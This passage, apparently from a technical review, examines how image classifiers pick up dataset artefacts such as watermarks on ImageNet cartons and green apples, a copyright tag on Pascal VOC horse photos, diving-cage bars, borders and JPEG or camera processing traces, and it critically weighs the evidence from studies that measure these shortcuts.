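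Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw the five images that activated each neuron most, with heat maps of the important regions. Because heat maps can be ambiguous, they also saw copies of the images altered to activate the neuron even more strongly. In one case the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the feature as spurious.

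The study covered 232 classes, mostly ones on which models were especially accurate or inaccurate. Workers judged five features per class, 1,160 in total, and marked 160 as spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes, bringing the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were in 15.

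These judgements rest on five pictures per feature, so the researchers checked whether the same neuron highlighted the same thing in other pictures of the class. In the earlier study, most workers agreed that it did for 152 of the 160 spurious features, based on the 65 pictures that activated the neuron most. The larger study extended the check to the top 260 pictures, about a fifth of a class, and most workers agreed for 96.48% of the features of the object and 86.83% of the spurious ones. The heat maps therefore do not reliably mark one thing for 83 of the 630 spurious features.

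To find out whether ordinary models use these features, Singla and Feizi added mild random noise to the marked regions and measured the fall in accuracy. They used noise because blacking the regions out would have made the pictures unfamiliar to the models. The clearest case was "drake", the male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

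Singla and colleagues tested 42 pretrained models in a similar way. Transformers were more sensitive to spurious regions than convolutional networks. Models that were equally accurate on ordinary images differed widely in accuracy when the researchers added noise to everything outside the object.

The figure of 357 classes is not a count of classes with artefacts in the sense used here. It may be too low, because the researchers looked at only five neurons per class and found more spurious features at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. But it also includes features that reflect the world more than how people collected the pictures, such as mountains behind an Alpine ibex. The same mountain neuron counts as part of the object for "volcano" and "valley". Singla and colleagues mention that a spurious feature can be good evidence, as when a bright flame hides the head of a matchstick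 but shows that one is there.

### Reading a classifier's weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method for finding shortcuts without asking people to interpret pictures. BEE needs an encoder such as CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space. A linear probe on such an encoder has a weight vector for each class in the same space, so a researcher can measure how close the class "fire truck" is to the word "firemen".

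The researchers first set each class's weights to the vector for its name, then trained the probe on ImageNet. They used a captioning program to describe the pictures and collected phrases from the captions. WordNet helped them to remove words for any of the classes, which left 368,170 candidate phrases. Each phrase c gets a score for each class k:

score(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − minⱼ (wⱼ · M(c))

Here w is a class's weight vector, M(c) is the vector for the phrase, and the minimum runs over all classes j. A phrase scores highly for a class if it is much closer to that class than to the class it resembles least. For each class, the researchers sort and smooth the scores into a curve, draw a straight line from its highest point to its lowest, and keep the phrases that score above the point where the curve is furthest from the line. Preparing the phrases for ImageNet took 12 hours, and training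 a probe took about two minutes.

To test three of the results, the researchers used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make pictures of an animal from one ImageNet class, with and without an object that BEE had linked to another class. They made 1,000 pictures for each scenario and checked them by hand. The table shows how the probe classified the pictures.

| Animal in the picture | What they added | Correct without it | Correct with it | Predicted as the linked class |
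|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% "fire truck" |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% "crossword" |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% "American lobster" |

None of the linked classes appeared as an answer for the pictures without the added object. The peafowl result is by far the most convincing, because the answer for nearly all the pictures changed to the class that BEE had predicted. In the two dog scenarios, more than half of the pictures with the added object got neither the right answer nor the linked one. Some of those answers may have named something that was in the picture, since ImageNet has classes for plates and for spaghetti carbonara. Shrimp also look rather like small lobsters, so the confusion between them may not come from objects often appearing together.

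A smaller test used ChatGPT-4o as the image generator. The probe recognised all 20 peafowl shown alone but only 10 of the 20 shown with a firefighter, and it labelled the other 10 "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report the same pattern in a few real news photographs. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one image generator.

They also showed the FLUX pictures to many models that others had trained on ImageNet without CLIP. All the models recognised nearly every peafowl when it appeared alone. When firemen were also in the picture, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell to 4.6%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that such concepts can cut accuracy "by up to 95%". Results varied greatly, even between versions of the same design. ResNet-50 reached 30.1% with its original weights and 80.1% with a newer set. ViT-L/16, a large transformer,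 reached 55.9% in one version and 97.4% in another, and the best version of the still larger ViT-H/14 reached 99.7%. Two models recognised the Bernese mountain dog more often with the shrimp and pasta than without them, by about 7 and 13 percentage points.

Păduraru and colleagues argue from these results that the association comes mainly from ImageNet and not from CLIP, although they say nobody can yet formally separate the two. The figures for the other models give only accuracy, not how many of the errors were "fire truck", which would be better evidence, as with the coloured digits. The gap between old and new weights also suggests that the training method matters a great deal, even when the final dataset is the same.

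The score has a similar weakness. Each weight vector starts at the vector for the class name, so "newspaper" may be close to "crossword" before the probe is trained on any ImageNet images, and the score does not subtract this initial similarity. The list for "crossword" also contains crochet squares and a checkerboard, which look like crossword grids. A high score can therefore come from an association in language, a visual resemblance or a pattern in the dataset, and the researchers need further tests to tell which.

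### What each search can miss

| Search | Can miss | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of attribution maps | Artefacts that don't divide a class into clear groups | Researchers who look at the clusters |
| Neurons described by people | Anything outside the five strongest neurons; cues with no particular location | Five workers per neuron, by majority |
| Class weights compared with text | Marks that captions leave out or the encoder does not represent | A word filter and an automatic cut-off; people check the test pictures |

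A watermark on cartons and a firefighter beside a fire truck call for different searches. The watermark tends to stay in one place, so comparing attribution maps suits it. BEE could easily miss it, because a captioning program is more likely to produce "a stack of boxes" than to mention the faint characters across them, and Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can lose fine detail. Firefighters appear in different parts of the picture but are easy to describe in a caption. If almost every picture in a class had the same artefact, clustering would have nothing to separate, but a neuron that responds to the artefact could still rank among the five strongest.

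All three searches also depend on the model used. Workers in the Salient ImageNet studies described neurons of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which may not use a faint pattern that an ordinary network relies on. Other approaches also need human judgement. Neural PCA breaks a class's features into components that someone has to interpret, and visual counterfactuals change a picture to raise a class's score, after which someone has to work out what changed.

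More recent methods tend to describe shortcuts in words, which makes it practical to search every class without crowd workers. Păduraru and colleagues compare one such method, BEE, with three others from 2024. B2T searches for words that are common in descriptions of misclassified validation images, so it needs images on which the shortcut fails. SpLiCE and Lg search for concepts that are unusually common in one class, which shows that a correlation exists but not that a model has learned it. BEE examines the model's learned weights, so it can find shortcuts without misclassified images.

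In one comparison, the researchers added the concepts each method had found to CLIP's text descriptions of landbirds and waterbirds, then measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with BEE's concepts, 48.1% with those from B2T or SpLiCE, and 46.1% with those from Lg. The differences between the methods are small, and the dataset's makers created the background shortcut on purpose. A fair test on ImageNet would need a list of its real artefacts, and only searches like these can produce one.

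## Do models recognise objects by watermarks and copyright tags?

Models recognise a few classes at least partly by watermarks and copyright tags. The best-studied cases are horses in Pascal VOC, an older image collection, and cartons and green apples in ImageNet. When researchers added the mark from each of these classes to pictures of other things, the model labelled some of those pictures as that class. How often this happened depended heavily on the model. In ImageNet, adding a watermark also causes many errors unrelated to the class it came from.

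### The tag on the horse photographs

Pascal VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, such as "car", "train" and "horse". In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of a picture as one long list of numbers for a simple classifier. The other was a pretrained neural network that the researchers trained further on Pascal VOC. Both did very well on the test images.

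Attribution maps showed that the two classifiers used different evidence. On some pictures of horses, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. Nobody had previously noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a copyright tag, which was distinctive of that category.

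The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and it no longer labelled at least one of the pictures "horse". The network's score hardly changed. The researchers also pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled "car", and the classifier then labelled it "horse".

Damage to the picture probably doesn't explain the lower score, because the same cut barely changed the network's score. The Ferrari example shows that the tag could outweigh a car in full view, but a single example can't show how often this would happen.

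The tag cannot have been the classifier's only evidence, because four-fifths of the horse pictures did not have it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to cluster the attribution maps and found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag. One of these groups contained upright pictures and the other wide ones, probably because the tag's position depends on the picture's shape.

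As with the coloured digits, a model did not always rely on an artefact in its training data. Only the Fisher vector classifier did so here, and it is hard to say why, because the two classifiers differed in design and the network had also been trained on other images before Pascal VOC.

### The watermark on the cartons

The watermark on ImageNet's carton images is harder to study than the horse tag because it lies across the middle of the picture, on top of the box. Anders and colleagues noticed it in 2020, and *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) measured its effect on a wide range of models.

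Many of the carton pictures in the training set have this watermark. Its Chinese characters name a carton factory or a contact person there, so the pictures probably come from sellers' web pages. None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, recognises 48% of those 50 pictures, compared with 76% of the whole validation set.

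Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the missing watermark. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, since some classes are harder than others and a plain box looks like many things: ResNet-50 mistook some of the cartons for a printer, a modem or a cradle. Heat maps are also inconclusive, because they highlight the area of the watermark but the box is in the same place. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why others had missed the shortcut. A better test is to add a watermark to the validation pictures and see how the predictions change.

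### Adding a watermark to the whole validation set

Li and colleagues added a watermark to all 50,000 validation images and called the result ImageNet-W. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in a row in thin, half-transparent white characters. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the six characters is about 36 pixels across, so the line runs almost from edge to edge and takes up about a sixth of the height. The text contains no factory name, so if a model responds to it as it does to the original watermark, the model has learned something about how such text looks rather than the particular names.

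They use two main measures:

- The **ImageNet-W gap** is accuracy on the watermarked images minus accuracy on the clean ones, across all 1,000 classes.
- The **carton gap** is the rise in accuracy on the 50 carton pictures once they have the watermark.

A model that ignored watermarks would score zero on both. Li and colleagues also report how much the probability of "carton" rises on average across all 50,000 images. Their main comparison covers 19 models, all from 2022 or earlier. The table gives some of the results.

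| Model | Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Change with watermark | Change on cartons | Change in average carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points | +7.56 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
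| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| Average of the 19 models | | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

All 19 models lost accuracy overall and gained accuracy on cartons. ResNet-50 had the largest overall fall, from 76.1% to 49.4%. This fall of 26.7 points equals the reported average carton gain by coincidence. The reported averages may be slightly off, because the 19 rows that Li and colleagues print average to an overall fall of 10.9 points and a carton gain of 27.3.

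ResNet-50's gain of 40 percentage points means that it recognised 44 of the 50 cartons instead of 24. This is a large change even for such a small sample, and much better evidence than the original gap between 48% and 76%. It shows that a watermark makes ResNet-50 far more likely to recognise a carton.

### Most of the errors are not "carton"

Most of the 26.7-point fall in ResNet-50's accuracy is probably due to wrong answers other than "carton". Li and colleagues do show pictures that the model now takes for cartons, including a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark. But the average probability of "carton" rose only from 0.07% to about 7.6%. If every picture that accounts for the fall had switched to "carton", the label's average probability on those pictures would be at most 29%. A label can win with a probability that low if every other label's is lower, but this is unlikely for so many pictures.

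This is even clearer for the other models. The CLIP model trained on OpenAI's collection lost 4.4 points of accuracy, while the average probability it assigned to carton rose by only 0.01 points. Its new errors have almost nothing to do with cartons. The text covers part of the object, adds edges, and makes the picture unlike most of the model's training images.

The watermark has a large effect on pictures of cartons but a small one on average, possibly because the same increase in the carton logit changes the model's answer only when "carton" already had a substantial probability. For example, if the watermark added 5 to the carton logit of every picture, it would multiply the odds of "carton" by e⁵, or about 148. For a picture of a plain box, a carton probability of 20% would rise to about 97%. For a picture of a goldfish, a carton probability of 0.01% would rise to only about 1.5%, and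 the model would still answer "goldfish".

The overall fall and the gain on cartons can even change in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of SWAG, a group of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, both as linear probes and after fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet.

| SWAG network | Overall fall, linear probe | Overall fall, fine-tuned | Carton gain, linear probe | Carton gain, fine-tuned |
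|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-32gf | 6.5 points | 4.5 points | 22 points | 30 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 18 | 24 |
| ViT-L/16 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 6 | 20 |
| ViT-H/14 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 8 | 18 |

In all four cases, fine-tuning on ImageNet made the network less sensitive to the watermark in general but more inclined to treat it as a sign of a carton. We would expect this if the general damage comes from unfamiliar text and the carton association comes largely from ImageNet's training pictures. The carton gains differ by three to seven pictures, so no single row would be convincing, and the rows are not independent because they all use the same 50 cartons.

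A watermark score that combines both effects can therefore mislead. ViT-L/16's carton gain of 34 points is almost as large as ResNet-50's, but its overall fall of 6.2 points, taken alone, would suggest that it has almost none of ResNet-50's problem.

### Does it matter what the text says?

If the watermark works mainly by covering part of the picture, other writing in the same place should have a similar effect. Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with six other texts.

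| Text added | Overall fall | Carton gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, in Chinese | 26.6 points | 40 points |
| "Shortcut" twice, in Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| The numbers one to six, in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| "Shortcut", in Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |
| "Shortcut", in English | 6.4 | 8 |
| The letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut", in Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |

The Japanese text did the least damage overall but still raised the number of recognised cartons by nine. The Arabic text did nearly three times as much damage but raised the number by only two. These results fit better with the model having learned to associate cartons with writing that looks like the original watermark. If the gain came from covering the picture, the Arabic text should have produced the larger one.

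Li and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the presence of a watermark and not to its content. What the words mean doesn't matter, since a text about shortcuts works as well as the name of a factory might. But their results show that the appearance of the text matters a great deal. The Chinese numbers also consist of six characters in the same position, but with far fewer strokes, and they caused less than a quarter of the overall fall and about half of the carton gain. Li and colleagues also write that complex Chinese characters, which look most like the original watermark, have the strongest effect.

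Complex characters also cover more of the picture, so these texts cannot fully separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of coverage. A stricter control would scramble the same strokes, which would hide just as much of the object without looking like writing.

Text might also help models recognise cartons simply because real cardboard boxes often have printing on them. This may explain some of the small gains from English and Arabic text. It is a less convincing explanation for the 40-point gain, and it does not explain why ResNet-50 labelled a hen as a carton.

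### Watermarked cartons outside ImageNet

The CLIP models in the first table classify a picture by choosing the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's. They were not trained on ImageNet's labels, but they still recognised six to eight more cartons with the watermark than without it.

Li and colleagues looked for a reason in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images with versions of 400 million and 2 billion pictures, and found cartons with similar watermarks. The sellers' photographs were on the open web, so captions in LAION that mention cartons could accompany the same kind of watermark found in ImageNet. Li and colleagues describe this as the first real-world example, to their knowledge, of a shortcut in a collection that large.

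The evidence that CLIP uses the watermark is weaker than the evidence for ResNet-50. If the watermark were equally likely to change an answer to right or to wrong, the chance of all the changes going the same way would be about 3% for six changed answers and under 1% for eight. These are the most favourable cases, because the result would be less surprising if a few cartons also went from right to wrong.

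The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's model. Its average carton probability on the carton pictures rose by only 1.75 points, compared with 12 to 14 points for the two models trained on LAION. Its six extra correct answers therefore probably came from pictures on which "carton" was already close to being the top prediction. OpenAI has not released its training pictures, so the watermarked cartons in LAION only suggest what those pictures might contain.

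Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, the newer test set from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 26.1 points, and it recognised seven more of the ten carton pictures. The two smaller CLIP models recognised no more cartons, and the one trained on LAION-2B recognised three more. With only ten pictures, a modest effect could easily go undetected. The probability assigned to "carton" on those pictures rose by between 4 and 19 points for all three CLIP models.

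### Changing a picture until the answer changes

Visual counterfactuals can reveal marks that nobody suspects, whereas the tests with horses and cartons began with a mark that someone had already found. A visual counterfactual is a picture that a computer has changed as little as possible to make a classifier choose another class. If a picture of a cougar is changed to make the classifier choose "cheetah", we would expect the cougar to gain spots. If letters appear instead, the classifier has probably learned to connect letters with cheetahs.

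Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from a picture x₀ and choose a target class k. They then search for the picture x that solves this problem:

maximise log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class, and ε is a budget for the total change. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image. The size of a change is:

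‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines which kinds of change count as small. When p is 1, changing one pixel value by 1 counts the same as changing 100 values by 0.01 each, and in practice the search changes a few pixels to extreme colours. When p is 2, the spread-out change counts as only 0.1 times as large as the single-pixel change, so the search makes faint changes all over the picture, including the background. Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5, for which the spread-out change counts as about 0.22 times as large. The 18 machine-learning researchers they asked to judge the results called 38.2% of these pictures realistic, against 33.8% for an exponent of 2 and 23.5% for an exponent of 1.

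At each step of the search, the program calculates which changes to the pixels would raise the target probability fastest. It then finds the permitted picture that goes furthest in that direction and moves the current picture part of the way towards it. Boreiko and colleagues run 75 steps from several starting points and keep the best result.

This is also how an attacker makes an adversarial example. With an ordinary network, the probability of the target class rises close to 1 while the picture shows no meaningful change. Boreiko and colleagues therefore use a ResNet-50 trained to resist such attacks, whose prediction changes only when recognisable features appear in the image. This network is only 57.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so anything found this way needs a separate test on ordinary models.

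### The watermark on the green apples

When the target class was "granny smith", a green apple, the counterfactuals kept showing shapes like letters, even though the apples have no writing on them. Boreiko and colleagues checked the class's 1,300 training pictures and found watermarks on 90, including 53 with the watermark of iStockphoto, a stock photograph company. Several ImageNet classes contain watermarked pictures, but Boreiko and colleagues write that only this one seems to have such a concentration of a single watermark.

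They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. In one example, the network that resists attacks classified a picture of a bell pepper correctly, with a probability of 0.95. With the watermark, it classified the picture as "granny smith", with a probability of 0.65.

The full test measured precision, the share of pictures the model labelled "granny smith" that really show one, and recall, the share of real granny smiths that the model found. The numbers of pictures below are calculated from the reported percentages, which fit a test set with 30 pictures of the apple.

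| Model | Overall accuracy, clean to marked | Apples recognised, out of 30 | Other pictures labelled "granny smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-resistant ResNet-50 | 57.5% to 50.4% | 22 to 21 | 14 to 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% to 62.3% | 28 to 25 | 3 to 22 |
| Noisy Student | 86.6% to 84.1% | 28 to 28 | 3 to 13 |

All three models labelled more pictures of other things as granny smiths, so the association is not limited to the network that produced the counterfactuals. But the increase was small. If every class had 30 test pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50's 13.7-point drop in accuracy means about 4,100 fewer correct answers, and only 19 more pictures were labelled "granny smith". Boreiko and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the lines in the watermark, which resemble parts of other objects, such as a bow, a safety pin or a reel.

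The watermark also did not help the models recognise real granny smiths. Boreiko and colleagues say that the number of missed apples stays essentially the same, but the ordinary ResNet-50 missed three more with the watermark than without it. It missed fewer cartons when the watermark was added, although there was less room for improvement on apples because the model already recognised 28 of the 30.

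The 19 extra pictures labelled "granny smith" could be an accident, so they would be weak evidence on their own. If the 4,100 lost answers had spread evenly over the classes, each class would have gained about four wrong pictures. But errors rarely spread evenly, and a class such as "safety pin" may well have gained more than "granny smith" did. The increase is more convincing together with the counterfactuals, in which letters appeared before anyone had looked for watermarks in the class, and with the count of 53 iStockphoto pictures.

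Noisy Student learned from both ImageNet and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures. Boreiko and colleagues take its errors as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same artefact. This is possible, but the errors could have come from ImageNet's labelled apples alone.

### The cage around the diver

Boreiko and colleagues found another unexpected feature, a grid of crossing bars, in the counterfactuals for white sharks. When they started from a picture of a coral reef and asked for a tiger shark, a shark appeared from the left. When they asked for a white shark, they got the grid instead. Similar grids appeared repeatedly for white sharks but not for tiger sharks or hammerheads.

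Many of the training pictures of white sharks show parts of the photographer's diving cage. Drawing a few bars was apparently an easier way to raise the probability of "white shark" than drawing a whole shark. The association reflects how people photograph white sharks, so unlike a watermark, it would also help with many new pictures. It would fail with a white shark photographed from a boat, or with another animal seen through bars.

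A counterfactual tests what the model uses, because the program has changed the picture and the probability has risen. It does not show how the model would respond to a real cage, since the search optimised the pattern of bars for this one network. Pasting photographed cages into other underwater scenes would test this, and would also show whether ordinary networks have learned the association.

The method found the cage without using any pictures of white sharks. A heat map can only highlight what is in a picture, so a heat map of the coral reef would not have led anyone to think of cages. The letters and bars were easy to recognise, but a slight change in colour or sharpness may be harder to spot.

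## Do borders, templates and file processing give the class away?

Borders and product templates seem to influence some of VGG16's answers, but they have been tested less directly than the carton watermark. Models also pick up traces of file processing that people cannot see, such as the strength of JPEG compression. In ImageNet, these traces are only weakly correlated with the classes. They caused much bigger problems in a dataset that paired ImageNet photographs with computer-generated pictures in another file format.

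### Borders and templates

The images in the **laptop** cluster found with SpRAy repeat one digital rendering of the back of a laptop, seen from a fixed angle against a white background. Only the design printed on the lid changes.

To test whether VGG16 uses this template, Anders and colleagues computed a concept direction from laptop pictures with and without it. For images from 100 classes, they mixed this direction in equal parts with the network's activity at a chosen layer. Mixing it in at either of two inner layers raised the average logit for "laptop" above the logit for the correct class. Mixing it in at the input layer lowered both logits.

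VGG16 therefore uses whatever the direction represents as evidence for a laptop. A heat map of the direction traces the outline of the rendered lid at the earlier inner layer, but marks only the corners at the later one. Real laptops have lids too, so this evidence is less clearly irrelevant than a watermark. The template is still an artefact because it repeats a single outline, which the network can learn instead of the variety of real lids.

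The **mountain bike** cluster contained pictures with a distinctive grey border and a watermark. VGG16's attribution maps marked the border as supporting the label, and accuracy fell when the researchers mixed the border's direction into images of other classes. But they do not report how many of the wrong answers were "mountain bike", so, as with the coloured digits, accuracy could have fallen only because the images had become unfamiliar. The direction may also represent the watermark.

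For the **ocarina**, a small wind instrument, Anders and colleagues describe the artefact only as a "colored pattern" that looks quite different from picture to picture. Mixing in the artefact's direction also lowered accuracy. They suspect the direction did not fully capture the pattern, because a model fine-tuned to ignore the direction still relied on parts of the pattern.

The evidence is weakest for the **stole**, a long scarf worn over the shoulders. A few pictures in this class have rounded corners. When the researchers gave the validation images the same corners, accuracy hardly changed. A concept direction cannot separate the effect of the corners from that of the stole, because every picture with rounded corners also shows the same person in the same blue stole. Removing the direction mainly reduced the influence of the corners at an earlier layer and of the blue stole at a later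 one. VGG16 may have learned to recognise this one series of photographs without giving the corners much weight.

### When the pattern is the object

Some images in ImageNet's jigsaw puzzle class are ordinary pictures, such as one of a panda, with the outlines of a few puzzle pieces drawn over them. Anders and colleagues extracted these outlines and laid them over every validation image. VGG16's accuracy fell sharply, and even a version they had fine-tuned to ignore the outlines reached only about 50%.

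They count the pattern as an artefact, but also say that in many of these pictures it is the only feature that defines the class. Without the lines, the panda picture is just a picture of a panda. A jigsaw puzzle is a picture cut into interlocking pieces, so the lines are part of what the label means, whereas a grey border is not part of what "mountain bike" means.

The insertion test is hard to interpret. If someone draws the outlines of puzzle pieces over a photograph of a dog and the model answers "jigsaw puzzle", the test counts this as an error, although many people would give the same answer. A model that ignored the outlines would do better on the altered photograph but worse on real puzzles.

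A particular stencil of puzzle pieces is easier to call an artefact than cut pieces in general. If the same few pieces appear in the same places in many pictures, a model can learn that stencil without learning what other cut pieces look like. Testing VGG16 on photographs of real puzzles with other cuts would show which it has learned.

### Formatting that people cannot see

Processing a picture also leaves faint traces in its pixels. Cameras and websites apply many of the steps in the table automatically, so pictures from one source have often gone through the same ones. The last column gives the number of options a classifier chose between in the experiments described below.

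| Setting | What it is | Values tested | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | How much fine detail the file format keeps when it shrinks the file | 75, 85 or 95 | 6, with chroma subsampling |
| Chroma subsampling | Storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness | On or off | (see above) |
| Sharpening | Exaggerating the contrast at edges | None, moderate or strong | 3 |
| Resizing | Changing the number of pixels | Half, same or double the width and height | 3 |
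| Interpolation | The formula that computes new pixels during resizing | Four common formulas | 4 |
| Exposure | How long light enters the camera | 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second | 16 |
| Aperture | How wide the lens opens | f/1.8 to f/11 | 17 |
| ISO speed | How sensitive the sensor is to light | 50 to 3,200 | 16 |
| Focal length | The distance from lens to sensor, which affects magnification | 4 to 200 mm | 13 |
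| Camera maker | The company that made the camera | Apple, Canon and others | 9 |

Sharpening, for example, compares a picture with a blurred copy of itself:

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred

With α = 2, a pixel with a brightness of 120 and a blurred value of 100 becomes 140. Pixels brighter than their surroundings get brighter, and darker ones get darker.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 pretrained encoders represent such settings. The encoders received only pixels, without the tags in which a file records its camera and settings. They fall into three groups:

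- 24 vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions.
- 11 supervised encoders. Two ResNets learned from ImageNet, and the other nine models from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet comes.
- 12 self-supervised encoders, such as DINO, which learn without labels, typically by matching altered copies of the same picture.

The researchers gave each ImageNet training picture a randomly chosen setting, such as one of the six JPEG combinations. They then trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the frozen features and tested it on new pictures. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for JPEG, 33% for sharpening or resizing, and 25% for interpolation.

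Vision-language encoders did best, and some exceeded 80% on JPEG, sharpening and resizing. Several supervised encoders, mostly versions of the convolutional network ConvNeXt, also did well. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Interpolation was hardest to predict, but the best encoders were still well above chance. The pattern was similar on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

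### Recognising the camera from the edge of a picture

Camera settings are harder to study because nobody can change them after taking the picture. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs that still had their camera information. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a photographer's style.

The subject of a picture can also reveal the camera settings. Bird photographers, for instance, often use long lenses. The researchers suppressed such clues by covering the central 95% of each picture, leaving only the edges visible. Encoders could then no longer recognise objects in ImageNet pictures.

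With part of the picture covered, the encoders could still predict camera settings well above chance. Random guessing would identify the camera's maker 11% of the time. All the vision-language encoders exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. Accuracy was higher when less of the picture was covered, which suggests that encoders also use the link between cameras and the subjects they photograph.

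These results do not show that encoders recognise the lenses or sensors themselves. Each maker's cameras also compress and sharpen pictures in their own way, and encoders may partly be detecting that processing. A strip of sky or grass can also remain at the edge of a picture, even if it is not enough to identify an object.

### What happens when processing goes with the label

Ramos and colleagues next tested whether the traces affect object recognition. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a test picture with all the training pictures and answers with the most common label among the most similar ones. For ImageNet they used the ten most similar pictures. They then varied which training pictures had the same processing as the test picture:

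| Arrangement | Training pictures of the right class | Training pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same processing | Same processing |
| All different | Different | Different |
| Processing helps | Same | Different |
| Processing misleads | Different | Same |
| Random | Random | Random |

When all the training pictures were processed differently from the test picture, or at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. When processing correlated with the label, accuracy changed substantially for some encoders, rising if the processing suggested the right label and falling if it suggested a wrong one. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation usually had almost none. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

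As an invented example, suppose two pictures of the same class have a similarity of 0.60, two pictures of different classes have a similarity of 0.55, and matching JPEG settings add 0.08. If no training picture matches the test picture's settings, the right class scores higher by 0.05. If only the pictures of other classes match, their similarity rises to 0.63 and a wrong class scores higher. An ordinary robustness test would miss this problem because it changes the processing of all the test pictures in the same way.

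The two arrangements that link processing to the label are deliberately extreme, since the researchers had to prepare a different training set for each test picture. They show how far processing can mislead a classifier, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

To test the effect of camera type, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find the other picture of the same scene among many distractors. Every encoder did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the given picture. One encoder was nearly perfect when they came from the other type, but found the right picture less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Because both pictures in a pair show the same scene, a link between cameras and subjects cannot explain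 this result.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders learn these traces because processing and camera settings go with labels and captions in the training data. They use two diagnostic measures:

- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts a setting from frozen features. It measures whether the information is available.
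- **Semantic prediction distraction** is the gap in object-recognition accuracy between the arrangement in which processing helps and the one in which it misleads. For cameras, it is the gap between the two kinds of distractors. It measures whether the information affects the answer.

To measure the link between JPEG settings and classes, they calculated Cramér's V. This number is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if they are as closely related as possible:

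V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of classes or settings, whichever is smaller, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if class and setting were unrelated. V was 0.047 for ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Models trained on ImageNet-21k also predicted settings better, and the settings interfered more with their performance.

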